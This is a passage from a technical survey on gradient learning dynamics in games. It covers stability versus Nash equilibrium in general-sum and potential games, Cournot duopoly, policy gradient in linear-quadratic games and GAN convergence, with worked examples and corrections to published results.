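The algorithm needs one gradient and two function values per step, and it restarts with a smaller s and a larger τ when its steps don't shrink fast enough. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that it converges to a local minimax point from every nearby starting point if the full Hessian of f is invertible at that point and the distance y has to move in response to a displacement of x is at most proportional to that displacement.

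If at least one such point exists and every stationary point of f has an invertible Hessian, the algorithm converges to such a point with probability 1 from any starting point that is not itself stationary. This global result relies on random restarts, one of which eventually lands close enough to a solution. There is no bound yet on the time this takes, which could be extremely long with many parameters. The cases where the minimax point is degenerate, or where y has to move disproportionately far, remain open.

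## A general-sum game in which stability and Nash equilibrium come apart

In a two-player zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium attracts the gradient dynamics. When the players' losses are not exact opposites, an equilibrium can also be unstable. Let

f₁(x, y) = ½ax² + bxy and f₂(x, y) = ½dy² + cxy,

where the first player chooses x and the second chooses y. Mazumdar and colleagues use this family to show that general-sum games, whose losses need not add up to zero, can have attracting points that are not Nash equilibria. The game vector field is v = (ax + by, cx + dy), so J = [[a, b], [c, d]] everywhere. Its eigenvalues have the sum a + d and the product ad − bc, and both have positive real part exactly when the sum and the product are positive. The origin is therefore an LSSP exactly when

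a + d > 0 and ad > bc.

It is a differential Nash equilibrium exactly when a and d are both positive, because a and d are the curvatures of the players' losses in their own numbers. The coefficients b and c do not affect this.

| (a, b, c, d) | Eigenvalues of J | LSSP | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | yes | yes |
| (1, 2, 2, 1) | 3 and −1 | no | yes |
| (2, 3, −1, −1) | 0.5 ± 0.87i | yes | no |

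Suppose the players of the (1, 2, 2, 1) game start at (0.1, −0.1). The first player's gradient, x + 2y, is −0.1, so x rises. The second player's gradient, 2x + y, is 0.1, so y falls. With step size 0.1, their distance from the origin grows by 10% per step. Both players benefit from moving away from the origin, because at (s, −s) each has a loss of −1.5s², compared with 0 at the origin. Neither could gain by leaving the origin while the other stayed there.

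In the (2, 3, −1, −1) game, y = 0 is the second player's worst choice when x is fixed at 0. The origin still attracts gradient descent, for the same reason as in the zero-sum examples. If we multiply f₂ by 3, the players have the same gradients as in the zero-sum game x² + 3xy + (3/2)y². Gradient descent on the original game is therefore the same as on that zero-sum game with y's learning rate set to a third of x's.

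The same rescaling works whenever b and c have opposite signs, so in that case every differential Nash equilibrium attracts. If they have the same sign, rescaling can instead make J symmetric, so every LSSP is a differential Nash equilibrium. If b or c is zero, the eigenvalues are a and d, and the two notions coincide. A differential Nash equilibrium can therefore be unstable only if b and c have the same sign, and an attracting point can fail to be a differential Nash equilibrium only if they have opposite signs.

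### Best responses and Cournot duopoly

If a and d are positive, the first player's best response to y is x = −(b/a)y, and the second player's best response to x is y = −(c/d)x. The product of the two slopes is bc/(ad), so the equilibrium is an LSSP exactly when this product is below 1. In the (1, 2, 2, 1) game, both slopes are −2. If y moves by 1, the first player's best response moves x by −2, and the second player's best response to that moves y by 4. In the (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1) game, both slopes are −0.5, so the same move in y changes x by −0.5 and then y by 0.25.

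Suppose instead that both players switch to their best responses at the same time. Two rounds multiply each player's number by the product of the slopes, so the players converge only if the product lies strictly between −1 and 1. Gradient dynamics also converge when the product is below −1. For example, the zero-sum game ½x² + 10xy − ½y² has slopes −10 and 10. Simultaneous best responses increase the distance from its equilibrium tenfold per round, while gradient descent with small steps converges.

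Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness*, also considers players who move continuously towards their best responses. When two players each choose one number, this process converges locally under the same condition as the gradient dynamics. The stricter condition therefore arises because players jump to their best responses instead of moving towards them continuously.

Economists often call the simultaneous updates Cournot dynamics, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who studied competition between two firms in 1838. In the simplest version, the firms choose outputs x and y of the same product, which sells for A − x − y per unit and costs k per unit to make. The first firm's loss is its negative profit, −x(A − k − x − y). The Jacobian is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and both best-response slopes are −½. Their product is ¼, so both ways of adjusting converge.

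With N firms, J has the eigenvalues 1 and N + 1, so the equilibrium attracts the gradient dynamics for any number of firms. But each round of simultaneous best responses multiplies the deviation of total output from equilibrium by −(N − 1)/2. Three firms can therefore cycle forever, and four or more generally diverge (Theocharis, 1960).

Hefti traces the problem to the simultaneity of the moves. At a symmetric equilibrium where each best response has slope s in every other player's number, the gradient dynamics converge when s lies between −1 and 1/(N − 1), while simultaneous best responses converge only when |s| < 1/(N − 1). If the players take turns, best responses converge over the wider range. Hefti supports this with calculations for small N and numerical results for larger N, and remarks that it is surprisingly hard to prove, but there is a short argument. Let eᵢ be player i's deviation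 from the equilibrium. To first order, each player's best response minimises the same function, ½Σeᵢ² − sΣeᵢeⱼ, in that player's own eᵢ, where the second sum runs over all pairs of players. Taking turns thus minimises this function one coordinate at a time, which converges from every start exactly when the function is positive definite, that is, when −1 < s < 1/(N − 1).

A duopoly can have an unstable equilibrium if there are large economies of scale. Suppose the first firm's marginal cost is k − 1.5x instead of k, and the second firm's is k − 1.5y. The Jacobian becomes [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]], exactly half that of the (1, 2, 2, 1) game. A firm that gets slightly ahead has lower marginal costs and expands, while its rival contracts. Hefti notes that in the Cournot model a firm's best response has a slope above −1 exactly when price falls faster than marginal cost as output rises. If both slopes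 are between −1 and 0, their product is below 1 and the equilibrium attracts. Here price falls by 1 per unit and marginal cost by 1.5, so neither slope is above −1.

Stability is also connected to the number of equilibria. Hefti considers games in which the players' gradients keep them away from the boundary, J is nonsingular at every equilibrium, and each player's loss has positive curvature at every stationary point. When two players each choose one number, such a game has a unique equilibrium exactly when every equilibrium attracts the gradient dynamics. Geometrically, if the two best-response curves have an unstable crossing, they must also cross somewhere else.

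*Global Analysis of a Dynamic Duopoly Game with Bounded Rationality* (Bischi and Naimzada, 2000) describes two firms that each adjust output in discrete steps along the gradient of their own profit. For some parameters, the Nash equilibrium attracts locally but not globally, so the firms return to it after a small shock but may not after a large one.

*On the stability of best reply and gradient systems* (Corchón and Mas-Colell, 1996) proves a general convergence result for gradient and best-response dynamics when two players each choose one number. With three players, the same dynamics can be chaotic, even under strong restrictions on demand and costs. Two players are easier partly because the gradient dynamics shrink every area in the plane if a and d are positive everywhere. This rules out closed orbits, because the area inside a closed orbit would stay constant.

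### Potential games

An exact potential game has a single function φ whose gradient in each player's parameters equals that player's own gradient. Then v is the gradient of φ, and J is the Hessian of φ and therefore symmetric. The players need not have the same loss, and they need not know φ. The quadratic game is of this type when b = c, with

φ = ½ax² + bxy + ½dy².

At an LSSP of a potential game, all eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix J are positive, so J is positive definite, and so are its diagonal blocks, which are the players' own Hessians. Every LSSP is therefore both a differential Nash equilibrium and a strict local minimum of φ.

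The converse fails because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from moves by one player at a time. In the (1, 2, 2, 1) game, φ has a minimum at the origin along each axis, but it equals −s² at (s, −s), so the origin is a saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues find it surprising, but not necessarily bad, that gradient descent avoids some Nash equilibria even in this well-behaved class. Gradient descent leaves such a saddle toward lower values of φ, and any minimum of φ is also a local Nash equilibrium.

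Since dφ/dt = −|v|², the gradient dynamics can't cycle. With small enough steps, φ also falls at each step of simultaneous descent. If the players start at random and converge, they almost surely converge to a differential Nash equilibrium, because almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle. This conclusion assumes that φ has no stationary point with a singular Hessian, such as the minimum of the one-player loss x⁴.

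In a weighted potential game, the gradient of φ equals each player's gradient times a positive constant that can differ between players. Balduzzi and colleagues recall this broader definition from Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Every quadratic game in which b and c have the same sign is a weighted potential game. The weights, like unequal learning rates, turn the Hessian H of φ into DH, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. DH has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix D^(½)HD^(½), which is positive definite exactly when H is. So in potential games, changing the learning rates never changes which points are LSSPs.

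### Rosen's condition

The eigenvalue test concerns one stationary point at a time. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave a condition on the whole game that guarantees a unique equilibrium and makes the gradient dynamics converge to it from every starting point. Rosen's players maximise payoffs, so the condition goes by the name of diagonal strict concavity. For players who minimise losses, it requires positive weights w₁, …, w_n such that

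Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ)ᵀ(vᵢ(z) − vᵢ(u)) > 0

for any two different points z and u, where vᵢ is player i's gradient. Rosen also allows constraints on the strategies, but the unconstrained case shows how the condition works. There can't be two stationary points, because the left-hand side would be zero for them. If z\* is the stationary point, the weighted squared distance V = ½Σwᵢ|zᵢ − zᵢ\*|² satisfies

dV/dt = −Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − zᵢ\*)ᵀvᵢ(z) < 0

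everywhere except at z\*. Every trajectory therefore converges to z\*.

There is a sufficient test that uses derivatives. Let W be the diagonal matrix that contains each player's weight once for each of that player's parameters. The condition holds if WJ(z) + J(z)ᵀW is positive definite at every z. With equal weights, this just says that the symmetric part S of J is positive definite. Unequal weights make the test much more flexible. The earlier game with f₁ = ½x² + 4xy and f₂ = ½y², for example, fails the test with equal weights. With weights 1 and 5, V = ½(x² + 5y²) and

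dV/dt = −(x + 2y)² − y²,

so the weighted distance falls all the time.

For the quadratic games with one number per player, the test requires that a and d be positive and that

4w₁w₂ad > (w₁b + w₂c)².

If b and c have opposite signs, we can choose the weights so that the right-hand side is zero. If they have the same sign, the best choice is w₁b = w₂c, which reduces the inequality to ad > bc. If one of them is zero, sufficiently unequal weights make the inequality hold. Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when the origin is both an LSSP and a differential Nash equilibrium.

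If a game passes the test, its equilibrium remains attracting when the players learn at different constant rates. Each player's learning rate scales that player's rows of J, so dividing the player's weight by the same rate leaves WJ unchanged.

### Separating potential-like from zero-sum interaction

*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* comes in two parts, both by Benjamin Chasnov and colleagues. The part on players with one number each describes J by four quantities. With signs adapted to losses and positive eigenvalues, they are

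m = ½(a + d), h = ½(a − d), p = ½(b + c), q = ½(c − b).

Here m is the average curvature, h is half the difference between the curvatures, p is the symmetric part of the interaction, and q is its rotational part. The eigenvalues are m ± √(h² + p² − q²), so the origin is an LSSP exactly when

m > 0 and m² + q² > h² + p².

The stationary point is a differential Nash equilibrium exactly when m > |h|. When m is positive, the point is stable exactly when m² + q² > h² + p², so more rotation can only help stability and more symmetric interaction can only hurt it. In a zero-sum game p is zero, and in an exact potential game q is zero. If the players have equal curvatures, h is zero and every LSSP is a differential Nash equilibrium. The (2, 3, −1, −1) game has m = 0.5, h = 1.5, p = 1 and q = −2. Its stationary point is stable because m² + q² is 4.25 and h² + p² is 3.25, but it would be unstable without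 the rotation.

The split extends to matrices when each player chooses several numbers. If B₁₂ and B₂₁ are the interaction blocks of J, the potential-like part is P = ½(B₁₂ + B₂₁ᵀ) and the zero-sum part is Z = ½(B₁₂ − B₂₁ᵀ). Chasnov and colleagues bound the eigenvalues when one of these parts is zero.

In a zero-sum game, P is zero, and the real part of each eigenvalue is a weighted average of the players' curvatures, by the earlier formula for Re(λ). The eigenvector of a non-real eigenvalue has equally long components for both players, so their curvatures count equally. The real part of such an eigenvalue therefore lies between the average of the players' smallest curvatures and the average of their largest. Its imaginary part is at most ‖Z‖, the largest factor by which Z can lengthen a vector. If every curvature of one player exceeds every curvature of the other by at least δ, and ‖Z‖ is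 at most δ/2, all eigenvalues are real.

In one of their zero-sum examples,

f = −x₁² + 3x₂² − 2y₁² − 6y₂² + k(2x₁y₁ + x₂y₂),

the first player is at a maximum along x₁. The origin nevertheless attracts when |k| exceeds √2, because strong enough coupling outweighs the wrong curvature.

In a potential game, Z is zero and all eigenvalues are real. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the players' smallest curvatures, μ the smaller of the two, and g the difference between them. The smallest eigenvalue of J is then at most μ and at least

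μ − ½(√(g² + 4‖P‖²) − g).

The upper bound means that coupling can never raise the smallest eigenvalue above the smallest curvature, which is again why an LSSP must be a Nash equilibrium. The lower bound limits how far coupling can reduce that eigenvalue. For example, let the losses be x₁² + 2x₂² and 3y₁² + 4y₂², each with the added term k(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂). The players' smallest curvatures are 2 and 6, and the lower bound is 4 − √(k² + 4). This bound is positive when |k| is below 2√3, so the origin is stable in that range, and it is unstable for every larger |k|.

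For games that mix both types of interaction, Chasnov and colleagues show that a stationary point is unstable if S has negative eigenvalues and the rotation linking their directions to the other directions is too weak to compensate. But such a decomposition does not by itself determine which algorithm works best. In *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers*, Sun, Ma and Mguni (2026) trained a system to combine solution methods for finite matrix games. The system performed significantly worse when they replaced its learned description of each game with measures based on such decompositions.

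### Unequal learning rates

If y learns τ times as fast as x in the quadratic game, the stability conditions become a + τd > 0 and ad > bc. A differential Nash equilibrium always satisfies the first condition, and the second does not contain τ, so an equilibrium that is stable at one value of τ is stable at every value. An LSSP where one player has negative curvature loses stability at some value of τ, as in the zero-sum games. In the (2, 3, −1, −1) game this happens at τ = 2.

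Chasnov and colleagues illustrate the robustness of attracting Nash equilibria with a nonlinear game in which each player chooses an angle. The curvatures at one Nash equilibrium are 0.4 and 1, and b and c are initially both −1, so the equilibrium is a saddle. When they weaken the interaction to b = c = −0.2, the equilibrium becomes attracting, and it remains attracting when y learns at a tenth of its original speed.

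For games with several numbers per player, Chasnov and colleagues give a condition meant to guarantee that a Nash equilibrium of a potential game is robust to changes in the learning rates. As printed, it requires the product of the players' largest curvatures to exceed ‖P‖², but the proof needs the smallest curvatures. For example, suppose x has curvatures 0.1 and 10, y has curvature 1, and a coupling of strength 1.5 links y to the first component of x. The largest curvatures satisfy the condition, yet the origin is a saddle. Chasnov and colleagues also write that Nash equilibria of potential games are in general not robust to changes in the learning rates, but as shown above, such changes never affect whether a point in a potential game is an LSSP. The corrected condition therefore tests whether the equilibrium attracts gradient descent at all.

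In general-sum games with more than one number per player, the learning rates can matter even at a Nash equilibrium. A small example is

f₁ = x² + 4xy₁ + 5xy₂ and f₂ = y₁² + ½y₂² + 3xy₁ − xy₂,

where the second player chooses both y₁ and y₂. The players' own Hessians are positive definite, so the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium. With equal learning rates, the eigenvalues are about 4.88 and 0.06 ± 0.64i, and the origin attracts. If the second player learns τ times as fast, the origin is an LSSP exactly when τ exceeds ⅔. At half speed it is unstable.

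Without y₂, the origin would be a saddle at every ratio, because the best-response slopes between x and y₁ multiply to 3. By contrast, x pulls y₂ up and y₂ pushes x down. This feedback keeps x and y₁ from diverging, but only if y₂ reacts quickly enough. The game fails Rosen's test for every choice of weights, since passing would guarantee stability at every τ.

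## Policy gradient in linear-quadratic games, which can miss the Nash equilibrium

In a linear-quadratic game, several controllers steer the same system, each to minimize its own quadratic cost. Mazumdar and colleagues randomly generated thousands of these games to measure how often a Nash equilibrium is a strict saddle, as in the (1, 2, 2, 1) game. In some settings, about a quarter of the games had such an equilibrium.

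With two controllers, the system's state s, a vector, changes from one time step to the next according to

s_next = As + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the controllers' inputs and A, B₁ and B₂ are fixed matrices. Each controller uses a linear feedback rule uᵢ = −Kᵢs and chooses the matrix Kᵢ to minimise the expected value of

Σ (sᵀQᵢs + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ),

summed over all time steps. Here Qᵢ and Rᵢ are positive definite cost matrices, so each controller pays for a state away from zero and for its own effort. The expectation is over random initial states.

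In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns states into actions, and policy gradient is gradient descent on the policy's parameters. If both controllers use it at once, they perform simultaneous gradient descent on K₁ and K₂. Fazel and coauthors proved in 2018 that with a single controller, policy gradient finds the best policy even though the loss is not convex.

### A small example

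A state with one component is enough for a Nash equilibrium that repels. Let s_next = 2.5s + u₁ + u₂, with initial state 1, and let each controller pay ½s² + uᵢ² per step. With the rules uᵢ = −kᵢs, each step multiplies the state by c = 2.5 − k₁ − k₂. If c lies between −1 and 1, the total costs are finite:

fᵢ = (½ + kᵢ²)/(1 − c²).

At k₁ = k₂ = 1, c is ½ and each controller has a loss of 2. Each rule is the best reply to the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian there is [[8, 80/9], [80/9, 8]], with eigenvalues of about 16.9 and −0.9, so the equilibrium is a strict saddle.

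The instability comes from free riding. If one controller works slightly harder, the other can save effort by working less, and then the first has to work harder still. From (1.01, 0.99), the gradient dynamics therefore move away from the equal division of work and lead to about (1.83, 0.27), where the first controller's cost is 4.57 and the second's is 0.68. This point is also a Nash equilibrium, but unlike the equal division, it is an LSSP. The third and last equilibrium is its mirror image.

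In linear-quadratic games, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium if the rules keep the costs finite and the initial states cover all directions. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves this by fixing every player's rule but one. The remaining player then faces the single-controller problem, where a zero gradient implies an optimal rule. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) shows that these games satisfy the n-sided PL condition, which also implies the result. So policy gradient can't converge to a point where one player is at the wrong extremum. If the players don't reach a Nash equilibrium, they don't converge to any set of rules with finite costs.

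### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles

The avoidance theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues applies to smooth games in general. The starting points that lead to strict saddles have volume zero if the step sizes are below 1/L, where L bounds the norm of J. When all players use the same step size η, the proof has three steps.

1. The update F(z) = z − ηv(z) never sends two points to the same place. If F(z) = F(w), then z − w = η(v(z) − v(w)), and the right-hand side is shorter than z − w unless both are zero. The matrix I − ηJ is also invertible, because ηJ has norm below 1. So F has a smooth inverse.
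2. The stable manifold theorem describes the points near a saddle whose later iterates all stay near it. They lie on a surface whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues of I − ηJ with absolute value at most 1. At a strict saddle, at least one eigenvalue has a larger absolute value, so the surface has volume zero.
3. If the players converge to the saddle, they are on this surface from some step onwards. Their starting point is therefore in the set that one gets by applying the inverse of F to the surface some number of times. A smooth inverse turns sets of volume zero into sets of volume zero, and a countable union of such sets still has volume zero.

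The bound on the step size matters in the first step, because a longer step could flatten a whole region onto the surface.

The published theorem also allows each player its own learning rate, but in that form it is false. The second step of the proof needs an eigenvalue outside the unit circle, and unequal rates can remove it. For example, let x minimise and y maximise

f = −(3/2)x₁² + 2x₁y₁ − ½y₁² + ½x₂² − ½y₂².

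J has eigenvalues −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the origin is a strict saddle. With learning rates of 0.02 for x and 0.18 for y, both below 1/L (about 0.236), the update has eigenvalues 0.94 (twice), 0.98 and 0.82, and the players converge to the origin from every starting point. The theorem becomes correct if one multiplies each player's rows of J by that player's learning rate and defines strict saddles by the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

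A second version covers noisy gradients, such as those that controllers estimate from samples when they don't know A and B. The noise must average to zero given the past and have bounded variance, and the iterates must stay bounded. All players use the same step sizes η_t, whose sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. The noise must also push each player in every direction, meaning that for each player i there is a constant bᵢ > 0 such that, for every unit vector e in that player's parameter space, the positive part of the noise along e has an expected value of at least bᵢ. Under these conditions, the probability that the players converge to a strict saddle is zero, even if they start on the surface that leads to it, because the noise pushes them off that surface.

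Neither version guarantees that the players reach an LSSP. If they converge, and no stationary point has an eigenvalue with real part zero, the limit is almost surely an LSSP, because the same proof also rules out points that repel in every direction. But they may diverge, cycle forever or move chaotically. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the gradient dynamics of a two-player game can be the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle, and those of a three-player game can be the chaotic Lorenz system.

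### How often the equilibrium is a saddle

In the experiment of Mazumdar and colleagues, the state had two components and each controller had one input. Each rule therefore consisted of two numbers, and J was a 4 × 4 matrix. The entries of A were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The other matrices were

B₁ = (1, 1), B₂ = (0, 1), Q₁ = diag(0.01, 1), Q₂ = diag(1, q), R₁ = 0.01 and R₂ = r.

In one series r varied between 0 and 1 with q = 0.01, and in the other q varied between 0 and 1 with r = 0.1. For each setting they drew 1,000 matrices A, and they repeated the experiment ten times. They found a Nash equilibrium of each game with Lyapunov iterations, which replace the nonlinear equilibrium equations with a sequence of linear ones. Then they computed J there by automatic differentiation and checked its eigenvalues.

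Depending on the setting, up to about 25% of the games had a Nash equilibrium that was a strict saddle. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest share. It first gives a range of 0% to 25% over all settings, but then reports a share of at least 5% for every q and r.

The 2019 paper gives the 5% figure for b = 0, where b is the first entry of B₂. It also reports a series with b between −0.5 and 0.5, q = 0.01 and r = 0.1 that produced no such games. That series may be the source of the 0%, but the discrepancy remains because the series includes values of b near 0, where the share should be close to 5% or more.

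The experiment tested only one equilibrium per game, so it also doesn't show that policy gradient fails in a quarter of these games. A game may have other equilibria that attract policy gradient, as the example with one state component does. The percentages also depend on the chosen cost functions, which penalize the first controller's effort very lightly.

In two of the games, however, Mazumdar and colleagues ran policy gradient and it did not converge. They started the players within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. J had eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06 in the first game, and 9.76, 0.54 and −0.01 ± 0.08i in the second. In both games the players moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle around it, and different starting points led to the same cycle. Near the equilibrium, the fastest-growing component of the players' deviation doubles about every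 66 steps in the first game, but takes well over a thousand steps to double in the second.

Shorter steps would not make these equilibria attracting, because eigenvalues with negative real parts repel at every step size. The average rules also stayed away from the equilibrium, whereas in the product game the averages of alternating updates approach it.

The avoidance theorem doesn't apply directly to these games. The costs are infinite when the rules fail to stabilise the system, so no bound L holds everywhere, and the set of stabilising rules isn't convex. The 2019 paper therefore shows that v is smooth wherever the rules stabilise the system, and repeats the proof in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. It concludes that players who start at random in that neighbourhood almost surely miss a Nash equilibrium that is a strict saddle.

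### Where policy gradient does converge

Policy gradient methods have stronger convergence guarantees in zero-sum linear-quadratic games. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves global convergence for three methods that use nested updates and project the policies back into a safe set. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) removes the projection by letting one player lead and the other follow.

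*Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games* (2020) studies general-sum games in which identical players affect one another only through aggregates of their states and actions. This symmetry reduces the proof of global convergence to the case of a single controller.

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium …*, allow different players and general interactions. Their game lasts T steps, each controller has a separate rule for every step, and random noise disturbs the state after each step. They assume a unique Nash equilibrium. Their main theorem concerns natural policy gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix at that step. The players' excess costs shrink by at least a fixed percentage per update if

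σ⁵/‖Σ‖ > 20(N − 1)²T²d · β⁴(C + ψ)⁴/(q²r²) · ((g^(2T) − 1)/(g² − 1))².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrices of the initial state and the noise. Σ is the sum of E[ssᵀ] over all steps at the equilibrium.
- N is the number of players and d the dimension of the state.
- β is the largest norm of any control matrix Bᵢ, and q and r are now the smallest eigenvalues of the cost matrices for the state and for effort.
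- C is the highest equilibrium cost of any player. ψ is the largest extra cost that any player's starting rules would cause if the others played their equilibrium rules.
- g, which is above 1, bounds how much the state can grow in one step.

A stricter pair of conditions gives the same kind of guarantee for ordinary policy gradient.

Hambly and colleagues name three differences between their games and those in which Mazumdar and colleagues found cycles: a unique equilibrium, separate rules for each step, and enough noise. They describe their condition as a lower bound on the noise, which helps the players escape traps and smooths their costs. But the condition doesn't depend on the overall amount of randomness. Doubling the covariances of the initial state and the noise also doubles Σ, C and ψ, so both sides of the inequality grow by a factor of 16. The condition requires the randomness to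 reach all directions fairly evenly and the controls to be weak relative to the cost of effort. In a two-player example that satisfies it, no entry of B₁ or B₂ exceeds 0.05 in absolute value.

Noise alone can't turn a saddle into an attracting equilibrium. An example is a one-step game with B₁ = (1, 0), B₂ = (0, 1), R₁ = R₂ = 1 and final-state cost matrices [[1, 4], [4, 17]] and [[17, 4], [4, 1]]. The noise arrives after the controllers have acted, so it adds a constant to each cost and leaves the gradients unchanged. The matrix that governs the interaction is [[2, 4], [4, 2]], twice the Jacobian of the (1, 2, 2, 1) game, so the unique Nash equilibrium is a strict saddle at every noise level.

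By contrast, using a separate rule for each step can make an equilibrium stable without noise. Suppose the system with s_next = 2.5s + u₁ + u₂ runs for T steps, and each controller has a terminal loss of twice the square of the final state. The equal division k₁ = k₂ = 1 at every step is still a Nash equilibrium. The gradient in a rule for step t equals E[s²] at that step times a term that depends only on the rules for step t and later. That term is zero at the equilibrium, so a small change in an earlier rule has no first-order effect on the gradient. J is therefore block-triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks, one for each step. Each block is a positive multiple of [[3, 2], [2, 3]], whereas with a single rule for all steps J was a multiple of [[3, 10/3], [10/3, 3]]. The weaker interaction between the controllers makes both eigenvalues of each block positive, so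 the equilibrium is an LSSP.

Without noise, E[s²] falls by a factor of four per step in this example, so near the equilibrium the rule for the tenth step is learned about 260,000 times more slowly than the rule for the first. Noise limits this slowdown because it keeps E[s²] from falling below the noise variance. Natural policy gradient removes the difference in speed by dividing the gradient by E[s²].

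Hambly and colleagues also ran natural policy gradient on Mazumdar and colleagues' experimental set-up, but over a finite horizon. It converged for suitable initial policies and step sizes. This test doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the horizon and the update rule changed as well. For games without noise, *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) warns that natural policy gradient may also fail without carefully chosen initial policies and step sizes.

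### Recent methods

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, stabilise policy gradient over an infinite horizon with a penalty. They choose any set of rules Gᵢ that stabilises the system and add to each controller's cost

p · E[Σ sᵀ(Kᵢ − Gᵢ)ᵀRᵢ(Kᵢ − Gᵢ)s], with p > 0.

This adds positive curvature to each player's own loss, as the pull towards the starting point does in anchored descent-ascent. For large enough p, all eigenvalues of the new Jacobian have positive real part at the equilibrium of the modified game, so policy gradient converges to it locally. In the example with one state component, if the guide is the equal division, the Jacobian there becomes a positive multiple of [[3 + p, 10/3], [10/3, 3 + p]], so policy gradient converges locally to the equal division once p exceeds ⅓.

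In practice the guide differs from the equilibrium, and the players converge to a compromise between the two. In a two-player test where policy gradient did not converge without the penalty, p = 0.001 was enough to stabilise the players close to the equilibrium, and larger values moved them further towards the guide. For nonlinear games, Li and colleagues compute the guide from local linear-quadratic approximations. Their method learned faster and more stably than existing methods in simulations of a line of vehicles and of six basketball players.

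Another approach is to look for games that are close to potential games. In an α-potential game, when a single player changes its rule, the change in one function, common to all players, differs from the change in that player's cost by at most α. Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, apply this idea to continuous-time games in which each player observes its own state and all players update by simultaneous gradient descent. According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), they prove that the error shrinks geometrically, and the symmetry of the interactions determines whether the limit is an exact or only an approximate equilibrium.

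## Generative adversarial networks near a perfect generator

In a GAN, the generator turns random noise z into artificial data G(z), and the discriminator gives every data point x a score D(x). Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and ψ for the discriminator's. The generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))],

where the second average runs over the real data and f is an increasing function. The discriminator therefore raises the scores of artificial data and lowers those of real data. In the original GAN f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), so f′(0) = ½ and f″(0) = −¼. The Wasserstein GAN uses f(t) = t and limits how steep D can be.

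Suppose the generator reproduces the real data distribution exactly, and the discriminator outputs 0 on and near the data. Neither player can then gain by a small move, so this is a local Nash equilibrium. The generator's loss is flat there, so convergence depends on the curvature of the discriminator's loss.

### A GAN with two parameters

The smallest example is the Dirac-GAN from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. All the real data equal 0, the generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator's score is D(x) = ψx. Then L = f(ψθ) + f(0), and the game vector field is

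v = (ψf′(ψθ), −θf′(ψθ)).

Since f′ is never zero, the origin is the only stationary point. Differentiating v there gives

J = [[0, f′(0)], [−f′(0), 0]],

whose eigenvalues solve λ² + f′(0)² = 0, so they are ±i f′(0). The origin is not an LSSP, and as in the product game, θ² + ψ² stays constant along every trajectory.

If θ and ψ are both positive, the discriminator increases ψ to raise the score of the artificial data, and the generator lowers θ. When θ reaches 0 the generator is perfect, but ψ is at its largest value, so the generator keeps lowering θ past 0. At θ = 0 the discriminator's loss doesn't depend on ψ, so the discriminator's update doesn't reduce the slope ψ.

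A zero-centred gradient penalty charges the discriminator for any slope at all. Here the slope is ψ, so the penalty adds ½γψ² to the discriminator's loss, and J becomes [[0, f′(0)], [−f′(0), γ]]. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − γλ + f′(0)² = 0, which gives

λ = γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both eigenvalues have positive real part for every γ > 0, so the origin is now an LSSP. Convergence in continuous time is fastest at γ = 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 for the original GAN. Both eigenvalues are then ½, and two steps of size 2 remove the error to first order. At γ = 0.1 the eigenvalues are 0.05 ± 0.50i, and the players spiral in slowly. At γ = 10 they are about 9.97 and 0.025, and convergence is slow again because the penalty keeps ψ too small to move the generator much.

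Random noise can replace the penalty. If we add normal noise with variance σ² to the real and the artificial data, J changes exactly as it does under a penalty with γ = −2f″(0)σ², which is ½σ² for the original GAN. The noise spreads the data out, so a sloping discriminator classifies some points wrongly, and because f is concave, these errors lower f more than successes of the same size raise it. For the Wasserstein GAN, f″ is zero, so noise does not change J.

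### The Nagarajan–Kolter theorem

A year before the Dirac-GAN was introduced, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved local convergence for a large class of GANs in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. Convexity can't explain their result, because when the generator and the discriminator are both linear, the concave f makes L concave in the generator's parameters too. The generator then minimises a concave function, even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

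At the equilibrium with a perfect generator, the Jacobian has the form

J = [[0, B], [−Bᵀ, R]], with R = −2f″(0) · E[ggᵀ] and B = f′(0) · ∇_θ E[g],

where g(x) is the gradient of the score D(x) in ψ. The average in R runs over the real data, and the one in B over the generator's output. The generator's own block is zero because the discriminator gives 0 to everything the generator could produce after a small change of θ, so such a change has no effect on L.

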